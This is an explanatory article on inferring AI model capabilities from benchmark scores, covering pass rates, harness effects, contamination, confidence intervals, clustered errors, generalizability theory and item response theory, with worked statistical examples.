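# From Benchmark Scores to Claims About What an AI Model Can Do, and How Confident to Be in Them

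## What a pass rate shows and what a capability claim adds

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the result is usually a single percentage. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers use benchmarks to compare models, track progress and judge whether a model is fit for some use. Most of these models are large language models, which are trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text and can then answer questions or write code. Popular benchmarks include mathematics problems, science questions, puzzles about everyday language and programming tasks.

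Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities, so a model that scores well on a set of mathematics problems is taken to be able to reason mathematically. The practice is understandable because, as Kearns points out, users and policymakers care less about how a model does on any particular mathematics test than about whether it can do mathematics, which determines whether it can file a tax return or teach a child. A test is a way to find out, but it is hard to know how much a score shows about that ability.

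### Items, pass rates and harnesses

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. The pass rate is the share of items that a model gets right or, if the model has several tries at each item, the share of attempts that succeed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for what most people call a benchmark.

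The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits under which the test runs. It turns each item into a prompt, sends it to the model, picks the answer out of the reply and marks it. Testers also choose how much randomness to allow in the model's output and how much computation it may spend on reasoning before it answers. These choices affect scores. The International Network warns that two companies serving the same model may deliver materially different capabilities, and that answers vary from run to run even with the randomness setting at zero.

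The rule for combining attempts matters too. A model that solves each item in half of its attempts scores 50% if the tester averages over attempts, and about 97% if the tester counts an item as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds. Both figures are correct. A pass rate therefore describes a model together with a harness and a scoring rule, so the percentage alone is incomplete.

### Performance and capability

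Suppose a model answers 200 graduate-level science questions, each with four options, and gets 150 right. Its pass rate is 75%. This example resembles results on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine.

The 150 right answers are performance, meaning what happened in one test under one harness. Capability is what the model is able to do across a stated range of tasks and conditions, and people can only infer it from performance. The distinction goes back to 1965, when the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance. Two students described in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) show why it is needed. One cheats and passes without knowing the subject, and the other knows the subject but fails out of anxiety.

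A language model can pass a test without having the capability being tested, or fail despite having it. If the model met the questions during training, a right answer may be recall. The opposite error can occur in the false-belief tests described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which check whether someone can follow what another person wrongly believes. A model without further training in following instructions may fail because it can't reply in the required format, even when the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings favour the correct one. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction between performance and competence to discount good scores and hardly ever to question bad ones.

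Each question has four options, so a model can get some right by guessing. If it either knows an answer or picks at random, a score of 150 out of 200 means it knows about 133 answers and guesses the other 67, getting about 17 of them right. It would then know two thirds of the answers, although it scored three quarters. This assumption is crude, because a model that can rule out two options will guess right half the time, and a model that knows an answer may still get the question wrong. Different assumptions therefore give different estimates of capability from the same score.

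In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already adopted some theory of what being capable means, whether or not they state it. Even taking a plain average assumes that all questions are equally informative and that all errors are random noise around a true level. Jo and Wilson argue that current models violate the second assumption, because their errors shift systematically with wording, formatting and context. Repeating a badly worded question does not average out the error its wording causes. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that an evaluator who wants to know about a capability therefore needs varied performance data and an account of what each task demands, which are harder to get than a raw score.

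### Five claims from one score

How much has to be added depends on what one wants to say. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, separate the measurement from the claim that people rest on it. That a system solved 15 of 20 olympiad problems is a measurement; that it has human-level mathematical reasoning is a claim, and the wider the gap between the two, the more evidence the claim needs. From 150 right answers out of 200, people draw claims like these:

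1. The model scored 75% on this set.
2. It would score about 75% on new questions written in the same way.
3. It knows graduate science.
4. It can help with research tasks.
5. It reasons scientifically at expert level.

The statement about this set is close to a plain record, but it can still be wrong because answer keys contain mistakes and harnesses misread replies. If ten of the 200 keys were wrong, the model's true score could be anywhere from 140 to 160. Changing "it scored 75%" to "it scores 75%" also adds a small inference about the model's expected performance on exactly these items, which the US standards agency NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

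A claim about how the model would do on new questions is a claim about a larger population of questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, calls performance across all questions similar to those in the benchmark "generalized accuracy". The model's score may overstate its generalized accuracy because it was lucky in the 200 questions it drew, or because it had seen some of them before, which evaluators call contamination. Suppose 60 of the questions had leaked into the training data and the model recalled every one, then got 90 of the remaining 140 right. Its score of 75% on the original set would still be correct, but it would score about 64% on new questions. To limit contamination, NIST began a testing programme in July 2026 that uses datasets developers cannot see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports.

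The claim that a model "knows graduate science" is about a different kind of thing. Accuracy on a type of question is what Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion, which can be measured directly, whereas knowledge of a science is a construct, an abstract property that can be measured only through indicators. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes the same contrast with rulers and scales, which measure a definite quantity. The claim about knowledge is also broader than the claim about new questions, because it isn't limited to questions with four options or to a particular mix of topics. A model might do well by eliminating implausible options but be unable to answer without options to choose from. It might also be strong in only some fields. NIST analysed the results of 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a version of GPQA, and found that the chemistry questions were particularly difficult. In the invented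 example, the model could also get 150 questions right by answering 95 out of 100 correctly in physics and biology combined and 55 out of 100 in chemistry. It would again score about 75% on new questions in the same mix, but few chemists would agree that it knows their subject.

Helping with research also requires a model to act, usually over many steps, and to leave someone better off. Research questions do not come with a list of possible answers, and much of the work is noticing when something has gone wrong. If a task required ten correct judgements in a row, and a model got each one right 75% of the time and could not fix its mistakes, it would complete the task without error less than 6% of the time. A model that checked its own work would do much better, but an exam score does not show whether a model does this. Whether a model helps also depends on what the researcher would have managed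 without it, for instance with an internet search, so measuring help requires studies of people at work. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment that Princeton researchers sent to NIST in March 2026, provides some evidence on multi-step work. The researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability, and found results consistent with field reports of a gap between benchmark performance and outcomes in real use. They call the findings preliminary. The study covers agents, which are models that act through tools, and does not test whether science exam scores predict usefulness in a laboratory.

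The claim of expert-level scientific reasoning is about how the model reaches its answers, and it compares the model with human experts. A model could be useful to a researcher, by finding papers or recalling a method, without reasoning as the claim implies. Salaudeen and colleagues find it unclear whether GPQA measures scientific reasoning or mainly specialised knowledge and memorisation. A fair comparison with experts also requires comparable conditions, and *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human participants often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. Even with equal scores, people and models might have different strengths. NIST found that question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond items were only weakly related to how hard the items were for models, which may mean that different questions are hard for people and models, or that the writers'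 ratings are inaccurate.

The five claims are ordered by how far they go beyond the evidence, but a later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. A model that fails the exam might still be useful for cleaning data. Companies do go directly from test results to claims far beyond them. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, cites Anthropic's statement that Claude shows "graduate-level reasoning capabilities" as the kind of assertion that needs checking against what the company tested.

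*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmark performance is highly unsuitable as a measure of competence that generalises across tasks. Salaudeen and colleagues take a milder view, which fits the example better. They argue that a test too narrow to establish reasoning may still support a more limited claim. In the example, doubts about whether the 200 questions call for reasoning do not weaken the forecast for new questions of the same type.

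### Three things called confidence

People attach the word "confidence" to all five claims, and they mean at least three different things by it.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method whose intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples. If a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly, and the questions are treated as a random draw from a large stock of similar ones, the usual interval runs from about 69% to 81%. In NIST's results, the interval for benchmark accuracy is narrower than the one for generalized accuracy because it leaves out the chance variation in which questions were selected for the test. Some pairs of models in those results may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

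A credence is the probability a person gives a claim, based on all the evidence they have. Suppose an evaluator computes the interval from 69% to 81%, then finds the 200 questions and their answers on a web page older than the model. The interval stays the same because it depends only on the marks and the number of questions, but her credence that the model would score near 75% on fresh questions should drop a good deal.

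Verbal grades such as "high confidence" or "low confidence" may express either a credence or a judgement of how good the evidence is, and these can differ. Salaudeen and colleagues grade the support for claims from GPQA as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and they describe the grades as subjective. A grade of "insufficient" means that the evidence for the claim has gaps, not that the claim is probably false. Somebody with other grounds for the claim might still think it likely.

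Much overclaiming comes from treating confidence in a score as confidence in a broader claim about capability. Running each of the 200 questions a hundred times would shrink the 95% interval around the model's expected score on them to at most about 0.6 percentage points either side. But none of the 19,800 extra answers comes from a question without options, a piece of research or a human expert, so they add no evidence for or against the claim about expert reasoning. The score itself bears a little on that claim, since a model that scored 25%, no better than chance, would be unlikely to reason like an expert. A narrow interval doesn't support the claim, because the interval covers only the sources of error that the statistical method includes, and whether multiple-choice questions require scientific reasoning is not one of them.

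Researchers, companies and regulators infer capability from scores in five main ways. Some treat the score as a sample of possible questions and estimate the result on the rest. Others follow psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, and read the score as a sign of an underlying ability. A third group defines capability as the difficulty a model can handle, measured, for instance, by the length of task it can complete. Validity researchers treat the score as one premise in an argument, and those concerned with dangerous uses compare capability findings with a risk threshold. These approaches differ on whether models have one general capability or several, whether scores carry over to dissimilar tasks, whether a score shows what a model can do or only what one test brought out, and how to assign confidence to a capability claim.

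## The score as a sample of possible questions

Many evaluators use benchmarks the way pollsters question a thousand voters to estimate how millions will vote. They treat the 200 science questions as a sample from a much larger set that the same writers could have produced, and the score of 75% as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole set. This view is attractive because it assumes little about the model. Evaluators don't need to explain how the model reaches its answers or define what it means to know a science, and anyone can check the claim by writing more questions. Evaluators can also use statistical theory to calculate the margin of error and to work out in advance how many questions they need for a given margin.

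*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the method for language models. At the time, developers commonly printed the highest score in bold without testing whether its lead could be due to chance. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test.

### Observed score, true score and error

The underlying idea comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century for testing people. They split a score into two parts:

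observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a test-taker would get over endless parallel forms of the test, which are versions that cover the same material at the same difficulty. The error is the difference between the score from one sitting and the true score. It must average zero and be unrelated to the true score, so that strong test-takers are no luckier than weak ones. If both conditions hold, the average over many parallel forms approaches the true score.

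Jo and Wilson doubt that these conditions hold for AI, and they add separate terms for phrasing, settings and context to the equation. If a model's true score is 79% and an awkward answer format lowers its score by four points, its average over repeated tests in that format will approach 75%.

### From one score to an interval

Miller similarly splits a model's mark on each question into its average mark on that question and a random part that depends on the particular attempt. The overall score therefore varies with both the choice of questions and the attempts at them. Its variance, which is the square of its typical error, is the sum of the variances from these two sources, divided by the number of questions.

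When every answer is simply right or wrong, the evaluator can calculate the standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and the population value, from the pass rate p and the number of questions n:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 150 right answers out of 200, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 69% to 81%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions. Some developers instead draw bars that extend one standard error either side, which here would be from 72% to 78%. Such bars contain the population value in only about 68% of repeated samples. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* says that most published bars have no clear label, so readers can't tell which kind they show.

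Averaging several runs of the benchmark reduces the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. If the model answers without writing out any reasoning, the evaluator can get the full reduction from a single run by using the probability the model assigns to the correct option.

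Miller advises against turning the randomness setting down to zero to save money on repeated runs. In a true-or-false test with the same even spread, a model at zero randomness always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question right every time or wrong every time. This triples the variance between questions, which more runs can't reduce. Because extra runs cost money, some researchers try to get more information from a few. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to five attempts per task, and its estimates track a reference based on 80 attempts.

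### Why NIST's two accuracies have different intervals

NIST's report AI 800-3 gives separate methods for estimating benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. The two estimates are often nearly the same because the evaluator computes both from the same answers, but the choice of questions adds error only to the estimate of generalized accuracy.

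Suppose the model in the example always gets 100 of the 200 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its expected score is 75%. With 75% as the observed score, Miller's formula gives these 95% intervals:

| Runs of each question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% to 80% | 69% to 81% |
| 10 | 73% to 77% | 71% to 79% |
| Unlimited | exactly 75% | 72% to 78% |

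After ten runs, further repetition does little to narrow the interval for generalized accuracy. A different model might always get the same 150 questions right and the same 50 wrong. A single run would measure its benchmark accuracy exactly, at 75%, but its interval for generalized accuracy would stay at 69% to 81% however many times the evaluator repeated the test. An evaluator cannot tell from one run whether a model's results vary between runs, because each question has been marked only once.

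NIST finds that the ordinary standard error gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy (accuracy across the wider set of possible questions) but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Error bars can also be too narrow for the claim a reader draws from them. Anthropic has labelled some of its error bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems". Bootstrapping means resampling the existing data many times to see how much the result varies. If Anthropic resampled only the answers to each problem, its bars show variation between runs, and a reader who took them as margins for new problems would be overconfident.

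The report also recommends a method that AI evaluators seldom use, the generalized linear mixed model. For right-or-wrong answers, it typically expresses the log-odds of success as a sum of effects, including the difficulty of each question. The analyst treats these difficulties as draws from a distribution and estimates its spread from the data, so the method is closely related to item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together. If an AI model has a 75% chance of answering an average question correctly, its chance on a question one unit harder on the log-odds scale is about 52%.

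NIST tested the mixed model on simulated results and on the results of 22 leading AI models, which companies offer through programming interfaces, on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, some of which analysts can check against the data. Analysts can also use the estimated difficulties to find faulty questions, since a question that nearly every AI model fails may have a wrong answer key.

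A mixed model also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether a logical argument is valid. The models' results varied more from question to question on the table task, and more between attempts at the same question on the logic task, so extra runs would improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score. The difference might also matter to somebody choosing a model, because failures that recur on the same questions are easier to work around than failures that come and go.

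### Questions that come in groups

The standard error of 3.1 points is right only if the questions are independent. Many benchmarks contain several questions about one passage, or one question in several languages, and a model that misinterprets a passage will tend to get all the questions about it wrong.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. For groups of m questions it is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. Suppose the 200 science questions come in 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3. The variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, so the standard error rises to 4.5 points and the interval widens to 66% to 84%. The 200 questions give an estimate about as precise as 91 independent questions would.

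Evaluators who have the mark for each question can instead compute a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. When Miller did this for Anthropic models, the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, was about three times what the simple formula gave. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only a tenth larger.

Real correlations vary just as much. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured them in two benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic consists of school mathematics problems generated by changing the details in fixed templates. For a small mathematics model, with scores averaged over 16 attempts, the correlation within a template was 0.74. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next when Qiu took 100 problems from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when the 100 problems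 came from only ten templates. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only about 0.04, and much of that was because some projects have harder tasks.

Qiu also tested whether the design effect can predict the loss of precision before anyone runs the test. On GSM-Symbolic, the textbook formula fell short by 13% to 21% because it assumes an unlimited pool of problems, and the pool was limited. With a correction for this, the prediction was within a few percent on questions that Qiu had held back. Estimating the correlation from the test itself works badly when there are few groups. When Qiu resampled whole projects to get intervals for programming tasks from only two projects, the intervals contained the right value 53% of the time instead of 95%. With one project, they never did. Evaluators with so few groups have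 to take the correlation from earlier results. Doing so produced intervals that contained the right value 93% to 98% of the time for average success per attempt, but it worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model gets 140 of the same 200 questions right, or 70%. If the evaluator has only the two totals, the standard error of the five-point difference is about 4.5 points. The interval runs from roughly −4 to +14, so the second model could easily be the better one.

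Access to the individual answers can change this. Suppose both models got the same 136 questions right and the same 46 wrong, only the first got another 14 right, and only the second got the remaining 4 right. The comparison depends only on the 18 questions where they differ. The standard error falls to 2.1 points, and the interval runs from about 1 to 9 points in favour of the first model. Pairing works because models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both equally. If the two models' question scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

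Detecting a small lead still takes a large benchmark. Miller gives an example in which pairing cuts the variance due to the choice of questions by a third. Even with no randomness in the answers, detecting a true difference of three points 80% of the time would take about 969 independent questions. With 198 questions, the smallest difference an evaluator could detect that reliably is 13.2 points with one sampled answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

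### Small sets and zero successes

These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. The approximation is poor when there are few results. A model that gets 19 of 20 questions right has a normal 95% interval of about 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the interval is the single point 100%, as if there were no uncertainty.

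Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the alternatives on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for which they had set the true success rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping did no better in the smaller sets. Two other methods worked well. One is the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0% and 100% and runs from about 76% to 99% for a score of 19 out of 20. The other is a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates on the results. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size.

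Miller recommends the normal interval for benchmarks with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for those with thousands, so the dispute is about smaller benchmarks. For a score of 150 out of 200, the choice hardly matters, since the normal interval is 69.0% to 81.0% and the Wilson interval is 68.6% to 80.5%. It matters more for expensive specialist tests, which often have only tens of questions.

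Tests of dangerous abilities often end with no successes at all, and there the normal interval is useless. Suppose a model fails 30 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 30 times. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A model with a success rate above 9.5% would have less than a 5% chance of failing every time. The result is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to 9.5%. A 9.5% rate matters if someone can keep trying, because 20 independent attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one success. To bring the bound below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 consecutive failures.

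How the evaluator chose the attempts determines what the bound applies to. Thirty attempts at one task give a bound for that task only. If the evaluator instead drew 30 tasks of one kind at random and the model tried each once, the bound applies to the average success rate across all tasks of that kind, and the model might still succeed every time at a few of them. In both cases the bound applies only to the harness used in the test, and a better harness might raise the success rate.

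### Prompts, graders and harnesses

Another evaluator might have worded the prompt differently or used a different grader. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends classical test theory to such choices. The analyst replaces the single error term with a separate variance estimate for each condition that could have been different, such as items, prompts, runs and graders, and for their combinations. The analyst then decides which of these the claim should generalize across, and divides each variance by the number of cases tested.

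Suppose the 200 science questions called for written answers, and that changing the prompt template typically shifts the whole score by 3 points and changing the grader shifts it by 1. The standard error of 3.1 points covers only variation across questions and runs. If we ignore interactions between these factors, the standard error for a claim across prompts and graders is √(3.1² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 points. Using ten times as many questions would lower it to 3.3. Spreading the original 200 questions over five templates would lower it to 3.5 without adding any questions. With one template and one grader, no number of questions could bring it below 3.2.

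Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to agents, using 22 benchmarks. They looked at what happens to a ranking when the harness changes, and measured reliability as the share of variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things in the ranking. For models across harnesses, the formula is:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

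M is the variance between models, and T and H are the variances that arise because particular models suit particular tasks and harnesses, respectively. R is the remaining variance, and t and h are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and the last term but doesn't change H/h. If M and H are equal and there are two harnesses, reliability can't exceed two thirds.

In nine of the benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. A leaderboard may therefore be a good guide to which combination did best but a poor guide to which model is best. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. For a claim about varied agent tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise that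 reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. These estimates are rough because most benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the estimated agreement between harnesses was 0.15, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58.

The conditions can be of any kind, as long as the results vary with them. *AI Cartography* (2026) divides the variance in scores among model architecture, benchmark, contributor and deployment.

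### A sample of which questions?

The main objection to the sampling view is that benchmark questions are not a random sample of any defined population. Experts write the questions that occur to them, and editors remove those that seem too easy or ambiguous. Jo and Wilson are willing to treat the questions as independent draws, though only from an "implicitly defined" distribution, and they doubt that the wording can be treated even that way. Each question could be phrased naturally in many ways, and the benchmark normally contains one phrasing, chosen by the question's author.

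How the questions were selected can matter more than the sampling error. Suppose the 200 science questions are what remained of 400 after the editors removed every question that an older model could answer, and that the new model would have got 95% of the removed questions right. It would have scored 85% on the original 400, which is outside the interval of 69% to 81%. The interval is correct for questions that passed the filter, but not for the broader set that a reader would think of as "graduate science questions". SWE-bench Verified has a similar problem. Its 12 projects all use Python, so the variation between them doesn't show how a model would do in another programming language.

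Defenders of the sampling view can accept most of this. Miller calls the population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", and the interval estimates how far the score might have moved if the same process had produced a different set of questions. Hardy and colleagues define their populations by how benchmark makers construct and grade tasks. They add that "these universes delimit the inference", so a result that carries over to similar tasks doesn't show that a benchmark represents real use. An evaluator who finds even this population too vague can report benchmark accuracy alone, which requires no sampling of questions.

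The reply succeeds for claims about more questions of the same kind, and critics can test it. They can ask the same writers for another 200 questions under the same rules and check whether the new score falls within the interval. It should miss more than one time in twenty even if both sets come from the same process, because the second score also has sampling error. Scores on two independent sets of 200 should differ by less than about 8.5 points 95% of the time. A larger gap would suggest that the writing process had changed or that the model had been trained on the old questions. Qiu's successful predictions are weaker support for the reply than they may appear. Qiu drew the test problems at random from a known pool, so the predictions show only that the formulas work when the sampling assumption is true.

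Sometimes an evaluator can draw the questions at random from the set the score is meant to describe. For example, a hospital that wants a model to sort referral letters can sample 200 of last year's letters, have doctors mark the results, and read the confidence interval as a statement about all of last year's letters. If experts wrote the exam by hand, the interval is better read as a rough minimum for the uncertainty about further questions, because it leaves out the editors' choice of questions. But if the editors deliberately balanced the topics, the score may vary less from one set of questions to the next than the simple formula implies. Qiu found this when holding the mix of subjects and difficulty levels fixed in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The nominal 95% intervals then contained the right value 99% of the time.

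## The score as a sign of an underlying ability

The sampling view lets us predict how the model in the example would do on more questions like the 200 it answered, but not how it would do on a chemistry exam without answer choices or on a programming test. To make those predictions, people usually assume that results on different tests have a common source. A student who does well in algebra, geometry and statistics will probably do well in calculus, and teachers explain this by saying the student is good at mathematics. Psychologists call such an unobserved quantity a latent ability, and they treat a score as a sign of it.

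The best argument for this view is that different tests have different faults. A multiple-choice exam rewards skill at ruling out options, and a programming test built from Python projects rewards knowledge of Python. No single score separates the ability from these faults, but the faults tend to cancel out when an analyst combines unrelated tests. Suppose each of ten tests has a correlation of 0.7 with the ability, and the remaining variation in each test is unrelated to that in the others. The average of all ten then has a correlation of 0.95 with the ability.

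The view can also be tested by estimating a model's ability from its scores on some tests, then checking whether that estimate predicts its score on a test it has not taken. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) argues that any evaluation meant to measure abilities should be judged by its success at such predictions, which psychologists call predictive validity.

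### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis, which the psychologist Charles Spearman began in 1904, is a method for finding latent abilities in the correlations between tests. The analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. In the simplest version there is one factor, and each score, once put on a standard scale, has two parts:

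score = loading × factor + specific part

The loading is the test's correlation with the factor. The specific part is everything else that affects the score, including chance. The method assumes that each test's specific part is unrelated to those of other tests. If so, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

Suppose science scores correlate at 0.72 with mathematics scores and at 0.63 with coding scores, and mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.56. The square of the science loading is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives loadings of 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for coding. The factor accounts for 81% of the variance in science scores but only 49% of the variance in coding scores.

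Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, so the analyst needs a fourth benchmark to really test whether a single factor is enough. If it is, and a test of image understanding has a correlation of 0.54 with science, the image test's loading must be 0.6 and its correlation with coding should be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A correlation of 0.7 between images and coding would call for a second factor. Researchers disagree about how many factors are needed to explain AI benchmark results.

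### Item response theory

Item response theory applies the same idea to single questions. Its two-parameter model gives the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P(right) = sigmoid(a × (ability − difficulty))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. With a = 1.5, a model of ability 1 has an 82% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and an 18% chance on one of difficulty 2. With a = 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%, so the answers would be weaker evidence of the model's ability.

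The analyst knows neither the models' abilities nor the questions' difficulties, and must estimate both together by finding the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. Difficulty here means how hard a question is for the models tested, not how hard people think it is. A score of 150 out of 200 is therefore not enough on its own to estimate a model's ability. A weak model could get that score on easy questions and a strong model on hard ones, and the analyst can tell these cases apart only by looking at how other models did on the same questions.

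Two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. Suppose four items all have difficulty 0, two with a = 0.5 and two with a = 2. Model A gets only the two weakly discriminating items right, and model B gets only the two strongly discriminating ones right, so both score 50%. The most probable ability is the one at which the expected total discrimination of the correctly answered items equals the observed total. Model B's total is 2 + 2 = 4, which gives an ability of 0.86, where the chance of success is 85% on each strongly discriminating item and 61% on each weakly discriminating one. Model A's total is 1, which gives an ability of −0.86. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.9, so four items are too few to conclude much, but the same weighting applies to a test of thousands.

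When two AI models answer the same items, the two-parameter model ranks them only by the discriminations of the items each got right, so the items' difficulties don't affect the ranking. Difficulty matters when the AI models answer different items, as in an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the answers so far.

A question has high discrimination if models that do well overall tend to get it right and the others tend to get it wrong. The method therefore gives little weight to questions with faulty answer keys, which is an advantage, but also to sound questions about a skill that most of the other questions don't require. If 20 of the 200 science questions were about reading laboratory photographs and the rest were text, a model that was excellent at reading photographs might get little credit for it.

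### Allowing for guesses

The two-parameter model implies that a very weak model gets almost everything wrong, which is false when there are four options. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c:

P(right) = c + (1 − c) × sigmoid(a × (ability − difficulty))

For four options, c is about 0.25. If all 200 questions in the example have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a score of 75% corresponds to an ability of 1.10 without the floor. With the floor, the sigmoid part must be (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75, or two thirds, so the ability falls to 0.69. An evaluator could check this by removing the options. The predicted score would then be 67%, provided the questions became no harder in any other way.

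Guessing also makes each right answer weaker evidence of ability. The standard error of the ability estimate rises from 0.16 to 0.18, and it would rise far more for a model scoring 30%, since most of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Because models can sometimes rule out options, the chance of guessing right may differ between questions and between models. Analysts need many answers from weak models to estimate this chance from data.

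### The same answers under four theories

Jo and Wilson tested how much conclusions depend on the choice of statistical model. They gave seven open-source language models eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and LMEntry, a set of elementary language tasks, with the questions worded in several ways. They interpreted the answers using four theories of capability, including plain average accuracy and item response theory.

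The third was a cognitive diagnostic model, which replaces the single ability with a list of skills. The researcher decides which skills each question needs, such as addition and subtraction for 3 + 4 − 1. In the version that Jo and Wilson used, an AI model needs every listed skill to answer correctly, apart from slips and lucky guesses. With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 25%, a model with both skills would answer correctly 90% of the time, and a model lacking one or both would do so 25% of the time. For the experiment, Jo and Wilson allowed partial mastery. The fourth theory, a Bayesian network, also lets skills depend on one another, so that evidence about one changes the estimate of another.

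Average accuracy and item response theory ranked the models in much the same order. Item response theory separated some models that accuracy could not, and it used fewer questions. One Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at finding words that belong to a category, but item response theory gave it a lower ability at spotting sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

The two skill-based theories mostly agreed too, but they differed on social reasoning. The AI models did badly at recommending films, and the diagnostic model could account for this only by lowering their social reasoning scores. Jo and Wilson's network included an extra skill, world knowledge, which also affected film recommendations. The network attributed much of the failure to world knowledge, so it estimated markedly higher social reasoning from the same answers. The scores could not show whether the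 AI models lacked social reasoning or knowledge of the films, because that depends on which skills the task requires. The study is small, with seven models and eight tasks, but it suggests that claims about which model is better are safer than claims about which skill a model lacks.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Developers rarely test all models on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark that distinguished between models in 2022 may be too easy for those of 2026. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presented an early method for comparing models across many benchmarks. A scaling law relates a model's performance to the computation used to train it. Finding one normally requires training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive, so Ruan and his colleagues used results from existing models.

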